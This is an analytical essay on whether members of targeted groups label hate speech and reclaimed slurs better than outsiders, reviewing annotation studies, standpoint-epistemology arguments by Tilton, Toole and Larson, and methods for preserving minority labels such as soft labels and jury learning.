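If membership were enough, members of a group should mostly agree about slurs aimed at them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* tests this most directly. Christina Chance and colleagues asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur that some members of their own community have reclaimed. The slurs were the n-word, the f-word (the slur for gay men) and the b-word, with 100 posts for each. Nobody outside the communities took part.

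The annotators answered up to seven questions about each post. Averaged roughly over the questions, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.15 for the f-word, 0.06 for the n-word and 0.21 for the b-word, not far above chance. The results for four of the questions were:

| Question | F-word | N-word | B-word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this use derogatory? | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.33 |
| What kind of reclaimed use is it, if any? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
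| If a group member wrote it, should a moderation system report it? | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| If an outsider wrote it, should a moderation system report it? | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.25 |

The negative figure may not reflect much disagreement, although it appears to show the most. Suppose six annotators each want 95 of 100 posts by outsiders reported, and each exempts a different five. Any two of them agree on 90 percent of the posts, yet alpha is about −0.05, because with so few exemptions they would agree about as often by chance. Black annotators might largely agree that outsiders shouldn't use the n-word and still produce a figure like this one.

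Annotators disagreed about the kind of reclaimed use. They had to choose between expressing pride, expressing camaraderie, and neither. They agreed unanimously on only 3 to 7 percent of posts, and when they did, the answer was almost always "neither".

The researchers also interviewed seven of the annotators, whose histories with the words differed a good deal. Both annotators interviewed about the n-word said their boundaries had shifted as they joined new communities and learned more about its history. That fits the standpoint version of the thesis, since the change was in their understanding, not their race. In both women-focused interviews about the b-word, people had first met it as an insult and only later, at college or online, as a friendly word. Someone who grew up speaking another language found the f-word more "chic" than that language's slurs.

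The sample is small and unusual. Chance and colleagues recruited through Black in AI, Queer in AI and Women in ML, networks for people who work in artificial intelligence, and they do not claim that the results generalise. The paper also gives six annotators for the f-word and nine for the b-word in one place, and the reverse in another. Its counts of unanswered questions fit nine annotators for the b-word.

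### What low agreement can mean

One reading of these figures is that there is no shared advantage. If a post has a right answer and the annotators keep giving different ones, some of them must be wrong. A little algebra shows how often. Suppose that half of the posts are derogatory, that every annotator is right with the same probability *a*, whichever kind of post it is, and that their mistakes are independent. Then:

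alpha = (2*a* − 1)²

The alpha for whether a use of the n-word is derogatory is 0.19. That would mean each annotator is right about 72 percent of the time, which is better than guessing but hardly expert.

Alpha would also be about 0.18 if three of the six annotators were right 98 percent of the time and the other three decided by coin toss. Both cases would count against the location version of the thesis, at least if it claims that any member would judge well. The standpoint version predicts something like the second case, with some members judging far better than others. Alpha can't distinguish the two cases, and the study had no independent answer key to tell them apart.

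The other possible explanation is that the posts had lost the context needed to judge them. One annotator took a joke about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. An interviewee said that, without context, some lines containing the b-word "could be nothing or hate speech". Knowing how a community talks doesn't help an annotator who can't tell who is talking to whom.

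The two questions about reporting provide a partial test, because they told annotators whether to assume that the writer belonged to the group. If annotators had disagreed mainly because they didn't know the writer's group, agreement should have been high once they were told. It stayed low, with an average alpha of 0.18 for supposed members and 0.15 for supposed outsiders. Knowing the writer's group is therefore not enough to produce agreement, although the annotators still lacked the conversation, the tone and the relationship between the people in it. A better test would show the same annotators the same posts with and without the full thread. *ModelCitizens* suggests that the thread might or might not increase agreement, since seeing the conversation brought in-group and out-group annotators closer together for only two of its eight groups.

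Some of the disagreement may also have been about policy. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report a post, and two people who understand a joke the same way can want different things done about it. The annotators generally agreed more on whether a use was derogatory, which is closer to a question about meaning.

Low agreement is not limited to in-group annotators. The crowdworkers who labelled misogynistic tweets in Hettiachchi and colleagues' study were mostly men, and their alpha was about 0.15. *IYKYK* included no outsiders, so it can't show whether they would have agreed more or less than the people the slurs target. It does count against treating one or two members of a group as speaking for the whole group.

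### Averages and individuals

In a much larger project, *Analytic Racecraft*, Martinez (2024) asked people in the United States how racist they found tweets against immigrants, and found a similar spread of opinion within racial categories. *Is psychology getting race wrong?* (Dolan, 2025) describes two studies, the first with a final sample of 306 Black, Latino and White participants and the second with 301 participants. The tweets concerned Donald Trump's border wall and his travel ban on several mostly Muslim countries, and ranged from calls for violence to coded political language. Participants rated each tweet repeatedly, on a scale from 1 to 9, over three separate rounds.

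The repetition let Martinez divide the variation in the ratings by source. If everybody gives one tweet an 8 and another a 3, the variation comes from the tweets and counts as agreement. If one person's ratings are always two points above another's, or if two people rank the tweets in opposite orders, the variation comes from the raters and counts as disagreement. Ratings that change from round to round are noise. Martinez also excluded people whose ratings were too inconsistent, so carelessness is unlikely to explain much of the remaining variation.

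White participants rated the tweets as less racist on average than Black and Latino participants did. But across three studies with 1,211 people, disagreement within each racial category was much larger than agreement, according to the abstract reprinted in Lewis (2024), *Caricatured*. Dolan reports that people in the same category disagreed about as much as people in the whole sample did. Aggressive wording accounted for much of the agreement. Political ideology, a preference for social hierarchy, and the belief that racial inequality comes from a lack of effort accounted for part of the disagreement.

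Martinez concludes that comparing racial averages creates an illusion of cohesive groups. The study is weaker evidence against the advantage thesis than it sounds, because the tweets attacked immigrants and Muslims, and the racial categories did not separate targets from non-targets. A tweet about the Mexican border, for example, does not target a Black American whose family has lived in Georgia for two centuries. A group tendency can also be real even if it leaves most of the variation unexplained.

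The study does rule out inferring an individual's opinion from a group average, a mistake statisticians call the *ecological fallacy*. Sap and colleagues' Black annotators rated anti-Black posts an average of 0.30 standard deviations higher than their White annotators did. If the ratings in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, a randomly chosen Black annotator would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen White one only about 58 percent of the time, so guessing from race alone which of the two was more offended would be little better than tossing a coin.

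Jiang and colleagues cite several papers, including a 2023 paper by Orlikowski and colleagues, for the finding that demographic characteristics do not predict how individual annotators label. This is compatible with the group differences that other researchers have reported, because groups can differ on average even when membership is a poor predictor of how any one member will label.

### Do attitudes predict more?

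If identity predicts so little, a builder might ask about annotators' attitudes instead. Jiang and colleagues had 43 British crowdworkers relabel 1,600 posts from two existing datasets on sexism and misogyny, with up to 23 labels per post. The crowdworkers also filled in short questionnaires on authoritarianism, how far they favour some groups dominating others, and *neosexism*, which includes resentment of feminism and opposition to policies that help women.

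Compared with moderate scorers, people who scored high on dominance or neosexism had roughly a fifth of the odds of labelling a post sexist, while those who scored high on authoritarianism had about 14 times the odds. The researchers suggest that authoritarian attitudes go with a protective kind of sexism, which may make people quick to object to insults against women. Men had higher odds than women of labelling a post sexist, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

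I would not rely heavily on these figures, because they come from only 43 people and those with *very* high authoritarianism scores did not differ significantly from those with moderate scores.

 

Agreement among the crowdworkers was also close to chance, with an alpha of 0.02. The pilot for this study, reported in *Revisiting Annotation of Online Gender-Based Violence* (Abercrombie, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), had suggested the opposite. It had 41 crowdworkers label 400 posts and found no significant link with attitudes. White annotators labelled more posts sexist than others did, but this difference would no longer have been significant after a standard correction for testing five demographic characteristics.

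Neither study had an answer key independent of its annotators' attitudes, so both show who flags more, but not who judges better. Hettiachchi and colleagues came closer to testing judgement. They had 109 American crowdworkers label tweets sent to seven public figures, and compared the results with their own labels, which an expert on anti-discrimination law had reviewed. Women and men matched the researchers' labels about equally often in the first round (63 and 65 percent), while left-leaning workers matched them more often than right-leaning ones (70 and 63 percent).

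These percentages are hard to interpret, because 90 of the 140 tweets were harmless and a worker who flagged nothing would have scored 64 percent. But the study also gives the share of tweets that each group flagged. Assuming that every group saw the same mix of tweets, the two sets of averages imply the following:

| | Hateful tweets flagged | Harmless tweets flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
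| Women | 58% | 34% | 0.6 |
| Men | 45% | 24% | 0.6 |
| Left-leaning | 49% | 18% | 0.9 |
| Right-leaning | 56% | 34% | 0.6 |

Women caught more of the hateful tweets than men did, but they also flagged more harmless ones, so they had a lower threshold for flagging a tweet. Left-leaning workers were better at telling hateful tweets from harmless ones. People who scored high on *benevolent* sexism in the sexism questionnaire, which treats women as needing men's protection, also flagged more tweets, but they agreed less with the experts.

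The experts may have shared the left-leaning workers' idea of hate speech, in which case the key favoured those workers. Even so, the result counts somewhat against the location version of the thesis, because these tweets gave women a fair opportunity to show an advantage and, by this key, they showed none. It counts less against the standpoint version, because we can't infer from someone being a woman who does online piecework whether she has thought through sexism with other women.

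### In-group and out-group at once

All of these studies classify annotators by one group at a time, such as "woman" or "Black". But people belong to several groups, and the effects combine. A Black woman may face stereotypes that neither Black men nor White women face, such as the "strong Black woman". The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw named this *intersectionality*. An annotator can therefore be an insider to a post in one respect and an outsider in another.

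*IYKYK* counted one interviewee as in-group for the f-word because they are trans and the word's target community was LGBTQIA+ people. People use the word against trans as well as gay people, but this interviewee had not reclaimed it. They thought of it as a word that gay men who are not trans had reclaimed for themselves, so they saw its friendly use as out-group language.

So the same annotator may have plenty of experience of the f-word as an attack and much less of it as a greeting between gay friends. They might be an excellent judge of a stranger's insult but a poor judge of the greeting, and a form that records only whether they are LGBTQIA+ would count them as an insider for both. Another annotator handled this problem by leaving posts blank when they also contained slurs for groups the annotator didn't belong to. Most annotation projects would treat those blanks as missing data,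 although they are useful evidence of where that person's knowledge ends.

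## Can people outside the group learn to see what its members see?

Cercas Curry and colleagues would let annotators say on the form when they lack the experience to judge a post. This only works if annotators know what they are missing. Someone who has never heard the accusation that gay men endanger children won't think to leave the wedding comment blank. Cercas Curry and colleagues would rather recruit people with the relevant experience, because they think even careful guidelines cannot replace a lifetime of it.

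The philosopher Emily Tilton thinks that claims like this can become an excuse. In *That's Above My Paygrade* (2024), she argues that people from dominant groups can come to understand oppression they do not face. She doesn't suppose that anyone could learn so much from a few pages of guidelines, so her view conflicts only with the further claim that annotators are largely competent only within their own experience "regardless of training".

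### Tilton's argument

Tilton criticises the "strong epistemic disadvantage thesis", the view that belonging to a dominant group places inescapable limits on what a person can know about important aspects of other people's oppression. Tilton's example is the philosopher Kate Manne, whose book on misogyny, *Down Girl*, concentrates on women who are straight, white and not trans. Manne explained that she would "inevitably" do a bad job if she went further.

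Few standpoint theorists defend the thesis outright. Tilton derives it from two claims that some of them do make:

1. Only marginalised people can achieve the standpoint of their group.
2. People without that standpoint face strong limits on what they can know about important matters.
3. Therefore, people from dominant groups face such limits.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Tilton rejects the conclusion because of a counterexample. In 1975 the white feminist Susan Brownmiller published *Against Our Will*, which argued that rape is a means of controlling women rather than random violence. As Angela Davis pointed out, the book also repeated the myth that Black men are especially likely to rape. If whiteness imposed inescapable limits, Brownmiller could not have known better. But her race only helps to explain her mistake and did not make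 it inevitable, since Gerda Lerner, who was also white, had criticised the same myth in print three years earlier and had connected it to the myth that Black women are promiscuous.

Lerner made the point in a documentary history of Black women, and wrote that Black women had seen the connection "very clearly". So the case shows that an outsider can understand such an insight and pass it on, but not that she would have reached it alone. Tilton accepts this and thinks outsiders are unlikely to start a standpoint.

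Some theorists might avoid the conclusion by weakening the second premise. They could say that the advantages of a standpoint are minor, like Quill Kukla's example of a city dweller's ease in a crowd. Tilton replies that people pick up such knowledge with hardly any work, so it is not a standpoint. Or they could say that outsiders can reach the same understanding but that only marginalised people's understanding should be called a "standpoint". Tilton finds this arbitrary, because the label would then depend on who understands something rather than on what they understand. That leaves the first premise as the one to give up.

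Marginalisation still matters on this account, partly because of what Tilton calls friction. An exhausted Black woman has direct evidence against the idea that Black women are naturally tough. An outsider may never see such evidence and may even be misled, since marginalised people sometimes act out a stereotype to avoid attention. Outsiders therefore have to start from marginalised people's experiences instead of their own. They can read what marginalised people have written, talk with them, and question the stereotypes they grew up with. Tilton thinks standpoints come in degrees, so a person who has done some of this work will tend to understand more than one who has done none.

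Tilton also calls the thesis politically harmful because, if ignorance is inescapable, nobody is to blame for it and the most marginalised people have to do all the explaining. That is a reason to hope the thesis is false, but it isn't evidence against it. Mills's work is more relevant to whether the thesis is true. If white people actively protect their ignorance, as he argued, at least some of it is avoidable.

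Well-meaning outsiders can also overestimate how much they have learned. The philosopher Mariana Ortega describes "loving, knowing ignorance" among white feminists who cite women of colour, profess to care about them, and still misunderstand them. A dataset builder should therefore be wary of relying on annotators' own judgement of how well they understand a group. Tilton suggests it is easier to find out whether someone has done the work of achieving a standpoint than whether they have achieved it.

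### Training like a doctor's

Toole compares consciousness-raising with medical training. Suppose a doctor and a patient read the same file, which records anxiety, a raised heart rate and a flushed face. The patient thinks of panic attacks. The doctor, who has more concepts and more practice using them, infers high blood pressure. Toole thinks consciousness-raising similarly gives people concepts that help them notice what they would otherwise overlook.

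Toole borrows the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account of expertise, in which experts have a stock of correct information and can use it to answer new questions. This helps to explain why guidelines have limited value. An annotator can learn from them that "strong Black woman" may be demeaning, but she also has to recognise the same idea when a post expresses it in words that aren't in the guidelines.

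Toole considers consciousness-raising both necessary and sufficient for achieving a standpoint. But the comparison with medical training is weak, because medical students take exams and doctors often find out whether a treatment worked. A consciousness-raising group has no such test, so its members could become more confident without becoming more accurate. An outsider's role is also unclear, since a straight man in a group of gay men has no relevant experiences to compare.

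### The dispute over allies

Other theorists deny that outsiders can achieve a standpoint at all. Tilton reports that Sharon Crasnow describes marginalisation as necessary but not sufficient for the privilege a standpoint brings. Phoebe Friesen and Jordan Goldstein likewise require both a marginalised location and critical reflection. In *Black Feminist Thought*, Collins writes that the "angle of vision" that comes from Black women's shared experiences is "unavailable to others". In the same book, however, she rejects as separatist the idea that only Black women can produce Black feminist thought.

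Larson calls this view the orthodoxy and argues against it. Larson uses "allies" to mean privileged people who understand that a group is oppressed, talk with and listen to its members, and act on what they learn. Larson argues that these conversations give allies secondhand knowledge with the same content as the members' firsthand knowledge. Toole and Larson both concede that allies may never know what the oppression feels like, but Larson and Dror deny that this feeling generally helps anyone understand how oppression works.

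Larson assumes that a standpoint consists of knowledge that people can pass on by talking. If part of it is a skill, as *Standpoint Know-How* suggests, conversation may not be enough. A gay man can tell a straight friend about every insult he remembers, and the friend may believe all of it and still miss the next one. The friend may still be able to learn, but might need practice as well as testimony.

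The dispute is partly about what to call a standpoint. For dataset builders, the more practical question is whether outsiders who have worked to learn what members see label posts as well as members do. None of these philosophers tests that, and the closest studies compare people who differ in several ways at once.

### Activists and crowdworkers

For *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) recruited feminist and anti-racist activists to label 6,909 tweets and had crowdworkers label the same tweets. (Waseem now publishes as Zeerak Talat and is one of Cercas Curry's co-authors.) The activists found racism, sexism or both in about 15 percent of the tweets, while the crowdworkers, by majority vote, found them in about 26 percent. For racism alone, the figures were 1.4 percent for the activists and 5.8 percent for the crowdworkers.

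In Waseem's study, activists labelled fewer tweets as hateful than crowdworkers did. This fits the half of the advantage thesis that concerns harmless speech. However, Waseem had no independent way to check which labels were correct, so the activists may just have had a higher threshold. Agreement between the two groups, corrected for chance, was 0.34. It rose to 0.70 on tweets where the crowdworkers were unanimous, which were probably the easier ones.

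Waseem also reports that software trained on the activists' labels scored about 91 out of 100, against 86 for software trained on the crowdworkers' labels. But each version was tested on labels from the same group it was trained on, so the scores measure how predictable each group's labels were rather than whether they were right. The activists' labels were easier to predict partly because so many were "neither". A simple baseline scored 78 on them and 71 on the crowdworkers' labels.

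Waseem's study cannot show why the activists differed from the crowdworkers. The activists had theoretical and practical knowledge of hate speech, but many of them may also have belonged to the groups under attack. Waseem treated them as a single annotator for privacy and did not report their race or gender. They could also skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowdworkers never saw the skipped ones, so the comparison leaves out the tweets the activists found hardest.

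### Local knowledge in Chicago

In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) studied 1,851 tweets with images from the online network around a teenage gang member in Chicago. Two African American Chicagoans, a community member and an outreach worker, labelled the tweets for aggression, loss and substance use. The researchers gave the annotators no definitions because they wanted to learn from them what the categories meant.

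Two social work students, one African American and one White, labelled the same tweets after substantial training. They learned about the neighbourhoods and the rivalries between gangs, spent a week observing 20 of the Twitter users, and practised on 100 posts with feedback. The researchers then calculated how closely the labels matched, on a scale where 1 is a perfect correlation:

| | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
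|---|---|---|---|
| Between the two students | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Between the two community experts | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Students against experts | 0.38 | 0.84 | 0.78 |

For loss and substance use, the students' combined labels matched the experts' combined labels at least as well as the experts matched each other. Combining labels tends to smooth out individual mistakes, which may have raised the figures in the last row. Even so, these figures give little reason to think the students missed much in those two categories. For aggression, however, the students matched the experts poorly and each other even worse.

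Patton and colleagues interviewed the experts about some of the disagreements. One expert had labelled a tweet as loss because they recognised the handmade card in it as the kind people send from prison. Both experts recognised a set of drawn faces as local rappers who had been killed. They also knew that "throwing up" a gang's hand sign shows allegiance while "throwing down" the sign shows disrespect, so a student who misses the difference may mistake a threat for a greeting.

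The experts differed from the students in local knowledge, work experience and training, and one of them was a man. Race alone cannot explain the contrast, because one student was also African American, and the researchers gave her the same training as her White colleague. The experts, who usually finished within 48 hours, also admitted that they sometimes chose the wrong label by accident. The study's categories differ from hate speech, so it is better evidence about how outsiders learn to read a community's posts than about who recognises attacks on that community.

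Local experts can pass some of this knowledge on. In the same project, Frey, Patton and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, hired two young men formerly involved with gangs, one African American and one Latino. The men interpreted 185 tweets and later answered the student annotators' questions. Their explanations included song lyrics, emojis, neighbourhood references and the timing of posts. Frey and colleagues conclude that this produced rigorously trained annotators, but their conference abstract gives no before-and-after scores.

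### Telling annotators about dialect

If outsiders misread posts because they lack a few facts, a researcher could supply those facts and see whether the labels change. Sap, Card and colleagues did this for African American English in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019).

They first examined two widely used datasets, one of about 25,000 tweets and one of about 100,000, using software that estimates a tweet's dialect from its words. The more strongly a tweet resembled African American English, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in the smaller dataset (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). The correlations with the hate speech label were much weaker, at −0.06 and 0.14 respectively. This difference is another reason to treat offence and hate speech separately.

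Models trained on these labels reproduced the pattern. The model trained on the smaller dataset flagged 46 percent of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9 percent in white-aligned English. Google's Perspective API had a similar problem, giving "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95 percent, although speakers of the dialect understand both as harmless.

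The correlations alone do not prove that annotators were biased. The smaller dataset's builders had searched for tweets using a list of hate speech terms, and such a search might have turned up more abusive tweets in one dialect than in another. Sap and colleagues therefore ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets and three separate groups of crowdworkers, about three quarters of them White. One group saw only the tweet. Another also saw its likely dialect, and a third saw the likely race of its author. For tweets in African American English, the share of "yes" answers was:

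| What workers saw | Offensive to anyone? | Offensive to you? |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Tweet and likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Tweet and likely race of author | 30.1% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of information made workers less likely to think a tweet could offend anyone, but only the information about race significantly reduced how often they were offended themselves.

This is a large effect for one extra line of text, but the workers were also told that they should know, before labelling, that certain words are harmless in African American English or when Black people use them. Some workers may have understood the dialect better, while others may have followed the hint or, as Sap and colleagues suggest, wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced.

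The experiment also had no correct labels to check workers' answers against. Some tweets in African American English really are abusive, for instance towards women. If workers became more lenient towards those as well, the information raised their threshold for calling a tweet offensive without making them better at telling abusive tweets from harmless ones. The researchers did not compare Black and White workers' answers, so the experiment cannot show that the information narrowed a gap between insiders and outsiders. There may have been little gap to narrow, since a later study that Sap also led, *Annotators with Attitudes*, found no significant racial difference in how offensive people rated posts in this dialect.

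### Reading emotion in the same dialect

*Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared how insiders and outsiders labelled the emotions in 875 tweets from Los Angeles. The insiders were three African Americans who spoke African American English, and the outsiders were nine people who did not speak it. Labelling emotions is a good test of whether outsiders can learn to see what members see, because it depends on tone, which is hard to explain in a guideline. For example, White readers may take "You're a fool" as an insult, though among African Americans it is often banter.

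The insiders saw more of nearly every emotion, including anger. The exception was disgust, which outsiders saw more often in tweets that used a lot of the dialect. Outsiders' labels also depended more on swearing and slurs. The n-word had an average coefficient of 0.29 in the statistical models of outsiders' labels and 0.17 in those of insiders' labels. The insiders seem to have relied more on grammar. Their labels were most strongly linked to a use of "done" that marks a completed action, as in "she done left already".

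The insiders seem to have judged the whole sentence, while the other annotators reacted to rude words. But there were only three insiders, and four of the 12 annotators co-wrote the paper. Dorn and colleagues also treated the insiders' labels as correct for tweets with a lot of dialect. Their finding that a popular emotion detector wrongly detected anger in 60 percent of such tweets, compared with 25 percent of the others, therefore depends on those three people being right.

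### Separating information from practice

In part, these outsiders lacked information. Somebody can tell an annotator which dialect a tweet is in, who wrote it, what a hand sign means, or what the wedding comment alludes to. But she may need practice to hear whether "You're a fool" is friendly, or to recognise an old accusation in new words. Practice may also help her notice when information is relevant. For example, a student who knows what throwing down a sign means still has to spot it in a blurred photograph.

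An experiment could separate the two. A researcher would collect comments about gay people whose writers had privately stated what they meant, pairing hostile comments with harmless ones in similar words. She would then randomly assign straight annotators to spend ten hours in one of five ways:

- **Information:** studying a guide to coded insults and their history.
- **Practice:** labelling comments and learning after each one what the writer had meant, with no explanation.
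- **Both:** five hours of each.
- **Discussion:** talking through comments with gay people, which comes closest to what Tilton, Toole and Larson have in mind.
- **Control:** labelling posts on an unrelated subject.

Gay annotators would go through the same five programmes, since training might help them too. Everyone would then label new comments, half of which would use codes from the guide and the practice set, and half codes that appeared in neither. The researcher could also reveal the writer's sexual orientation for a random half of the comments, to measure how much that fact alone helps. She would compare the annotators' sensitivity rather than the number of comments they flagged.

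If outsiders lack only information, those who studied the guide should do about as well as gay annotators on the codes it covers, and practice should add little. If they need a skill, the guide should help much less with unfamiliar codes, and the annotators who practised should do better on those.

If straight annotators caught up, Cercas Curry and colleagues could no longer say that competence is limited to lived experience regardless of training, at least for comments like these. Failure to catch up would be weaker evidence against Tilton, who could reply that ten hours is very little work compared with what achieving a standpoint takes.

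## What happens to a minority's labels when a dataset is built?

Better judgement, whether from experience or training, improves a dataset only if it survives the steps that combine several people's labels into one. An invented example shows how easily it can be lost. Suppose in-group annotators make up 15 percent of the pool and recognise a coded insult 90 percent of the time, while other annotators recognise it 30 percent of the time. The dataset builder assigns five random annotators to each post and takes a majority vote.

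A random annotator from this pool flags the insult 39 percent of the time. In a panel of five, the chance that at least three flag it is about 30 percent, which is no better than one outsider working alone. About 44 percent of the panels contain no in-group annotator, and fewer than 3 percent have an in-group majority.

The builder might respond by reserving one seat for an in-group annotator and giving the other four to outsiders. This raises the figure only to 32 percent, the same as for the earlier five-person panel, because the in-group annotator still needs two outsiders to agree with her. The reserved seat helps even less if the outsiders tend to miss the same insults. With three reserved seats, the panel flags 86 percent.

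Whether that is an improvement depends on how in-group annotators label harmless posts. Suppose outsiders wrongly flag 10 percent of them. The last two columns of the table show what happens if in-group annotators also flag 10 percent, and if they flag 40 percent:

| Panel of five | Coded insults flagged | Harmless posts flagged (in-group rate 10%) | Harmless posts flagged (in-group rate 40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
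| Random | 30% | 1% | 2% |
| One in-group seat | 32% | 1% | 2% |
| Two in-group seats | 57% | 1% | 6% |
| Three in-group seats | 86% | 1% | 12% |

In the last column, three reserved seats multiply the false alarms by five. If 50 posts out of 1,000 contain the insult, random panels catch 15 of them and wrongly flag 23 harmless posts. Panels with three in-group seats catch 43 and wrongly flag 117. The in-group annotators have better sensitivity than the outsiders (1.53 against 0.76) but a lower threshold for flagging, and reserving seats for them means both affect the dataset's labels. Where outsiders over-flag, as Suvarna and colleagues found for posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people, reserved seats would reduce false alarms instead.

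Real annotator pools can be lopsided too. Fleisig and colleagues note that American workers on Mechanical Turk, a large crowdwork site, are disproportionately White and young. Many projects also let one person label as many posts as they like, so a few prolific annotators can dominate a dataset. Fleisig and colleagues cite Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and colleagues, who found that combined labels agree more with White annotators' labels than with those of other annotators.

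### Perspectival homogenization

The perspectival homogenization that Fazelpour and Fleisher describe includes weakening relevant disagreement as well as removing it, and it isn't limited to voting. A majority vote removes the lone in-group annotator's label, while an average weakens it, since her "very toxic" still moves the score a little. A builder can also homogenize a dataset before anyone votes, by recruiting too few people who know the insult, or afterwards, by publishing only the gold labels.

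The concept applies to a single system, so it differs from the problem of many companies relying on the same model. Two platforms could each ignore a different minority and make quite different mistakes, and both would be homogenized in this sense.

Fazelpour and Fleisher want builders to look for the problem at every stage instead of waiting to test the finished product. One reason is that the team that collects the labels often has no control over the models other organisations train on them. Another is that a late correction may not fix the cause, such as the loss of in-group dissent from the gold labels.

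### Keeping every label

The simplest alternative is to train on *soft labels*, meaning the share of annotators who chose each label. In the invented pool, coded insults would get an average target of 0.39. Harmless posts would get about 0.15 if in-group annotators over-flag them, and 0.10 if they don't. A model could learn to tell the insults from the harmless posts, even though a majority vote would usually call both harmless.

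However, a share does not show who disagreed. A crude joke that 39 percent of every group dislikes would get the same target as the coded insult. To tell the two apart, a model has to learn how particular annotators label.

In *Dealing with Disagreements*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021) trained such models on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech. Their most successful version used one language model for all the annotators, with a separate output layer trained on each person's labels. To classify a new post, it predicted all 18 labels and took a majority vote.

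The shared model scored 59.5 out of 100 on F1, which combines the share of hateful posts a system catches with the share of its flags that are correct. An ordinary model trained on majority labels scored 57.3. Training a separate model for each annotator took about seven times as long as training the shared one and scored only 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

These scores measure how well each system predicted the majority's label, so they cannot show whether it preserved a minority's knowledge. The final vote may even discard more of that knowledge than the original vote did. Suppose a system perfectly imitates 100 annotators from the invented pool, 15 of them in-group. If all 100 simulated annotators vote on each coded insult, and their labels are independent, a majority will flag fewer than 1 percent of the insults. Small panels flag an insult by chance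 more often than the whole pool does.

Newer studies have partly superseded these results. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) grouped annotators who tended to agree with each other and modelled each group instead of each person. The group models outperformed both majority labels and individual models, and required fewer resources than modelling everyone.

A less encouraging result comes from Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*. They used HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 posts that three crowdworkers each had labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on almost half of the training posts. The researchers trained one model on majority labels, one on soft labels and one with a separate output for each of 106 annotators, whose predictions they averaged:

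| Model | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on contested posts | Contested posts where the model matched a minority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80% | 58% | 29% |
| Soft labels | 80% | 58% | 31% |
| Separate annotators | 83% | 55% | 31% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changing the training method cannot recover what majority voting discards. Accuracy against majority labels is again a poor test of this. The last column is more relevant, and it hardly changed. But as they acknowledge, averaging the separate predictions may have removed minority views that the model had learned. The third model was at least less confident when it was wrong about posts on the border between hateful and offensive, with an average confidence of 50 percent, compared with 71 percent for the majority-label model.

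The researchers also checked whether annotators disagreed because some had misread the posts. HateXplain's annotators had highlighted the words that decided their labels, and those who labelled these borderline posts differently often highlighted much the same words. The researchers think this points to different thresholds for hate. But two people can highlight "strong Black woman" and understand it differently, so a difference in knowledge could produce the same pattern.

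In *What Majority Labels Hide* (November 2026), Bazaid and Zubiaga compared the same three approaches on 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled the comments for sexism against women. Soft labels brought the models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. Neither soft labels nor separate annotator models reliably identified which comments people would disagree about. This is disappointing because Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues had hoped platforms could use predicted disagreement to decide which posts to send to human moderators.

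Each of Bazaid and Zubiaga's panels had two men and one woman. If the woman alone recognised a remark as sexist, a majority vote would discard her label. Because the researchers published the individual labels, others can check how often that happened.

### Choosing a jury

If a final vote can undo the benefit of modelling annotators separately, someone has to decide whose predicted labels count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the system's user decide. Their method works as follows:

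1. The user fills 12 seats by specifying characteristics, for example four Black women, four White men and four Hispanic people of any gender.
2. The system picks annotators from the dataset who fit the seats.
3. It predicts how each of them would rate the post, using the post's text, the annotator's groups and that annotator's past ratings.
4. It averages the 12 predictions.
5. It repeats this with 100 different juries of the same composition and reports the median result.

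The user can change the jury to suit the post, or ask for the smallest change in the jury's makeup that would reverse the decision. The jurors never discuss anything, so nobody explains what a coded insult means.

The researchers tested jury learning on about 107,000 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators. An ordinary model's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by an average of 0.90 points. Jury learning reduced this error to 0.61. A version given annotators' groups but not their individual histories reduced it only to 0.81, so most of the improvement came from treating annotators as individuals. The ordinary model's error was especially high for Black annotators, at 1.12, and jury learning reduced that to 0.65.

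Gordon and colleagues also asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries. In the 16 juries the researchers analysed, the proportion of non-White members was 2.9 times that among the dataset's annotators. Using these juries instead of the ordinary model changed, on average, 13.6 percent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic or harmless. The changes were concentrated on comments that the original annotators had disagreed about. The study had no independent answer key, so it cannot show whether the new decisions were better.

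A few reserved seats may not be enough here either. In one of the paper's scenarios, a community gives four of the 12 seats to the group that a post concerns, and outsiders fill the other eight. At the invented rates of 90 percent for group members and 30 percent for outsiders, the average juror would have exactly a 50 percent chance of flagging the coded insult. The group would need a fifth seat to raise that average above 50 percent.

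### Predicting what the targeted group would say

A moderator who does not recognise an insult may not know which group's ratings to consult. *When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) therefore automates the choice with two models. The first identifies the group a post may harm. The second predicts how annotators from that group would rate the post, based on their demographics and their answers to a short survey about online life. If the group's predicted rating differs from the majority's, a platform could send the post to a human moderator.

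They used the same ratings as Gordon and colleagues. For targeted groups, the average error in predicting the group's mean rating fell 22 percent, from 0.76 to 0.59. The model that identifies the target was exactly right for 58 of 100 test comments and at least partly right for 81.

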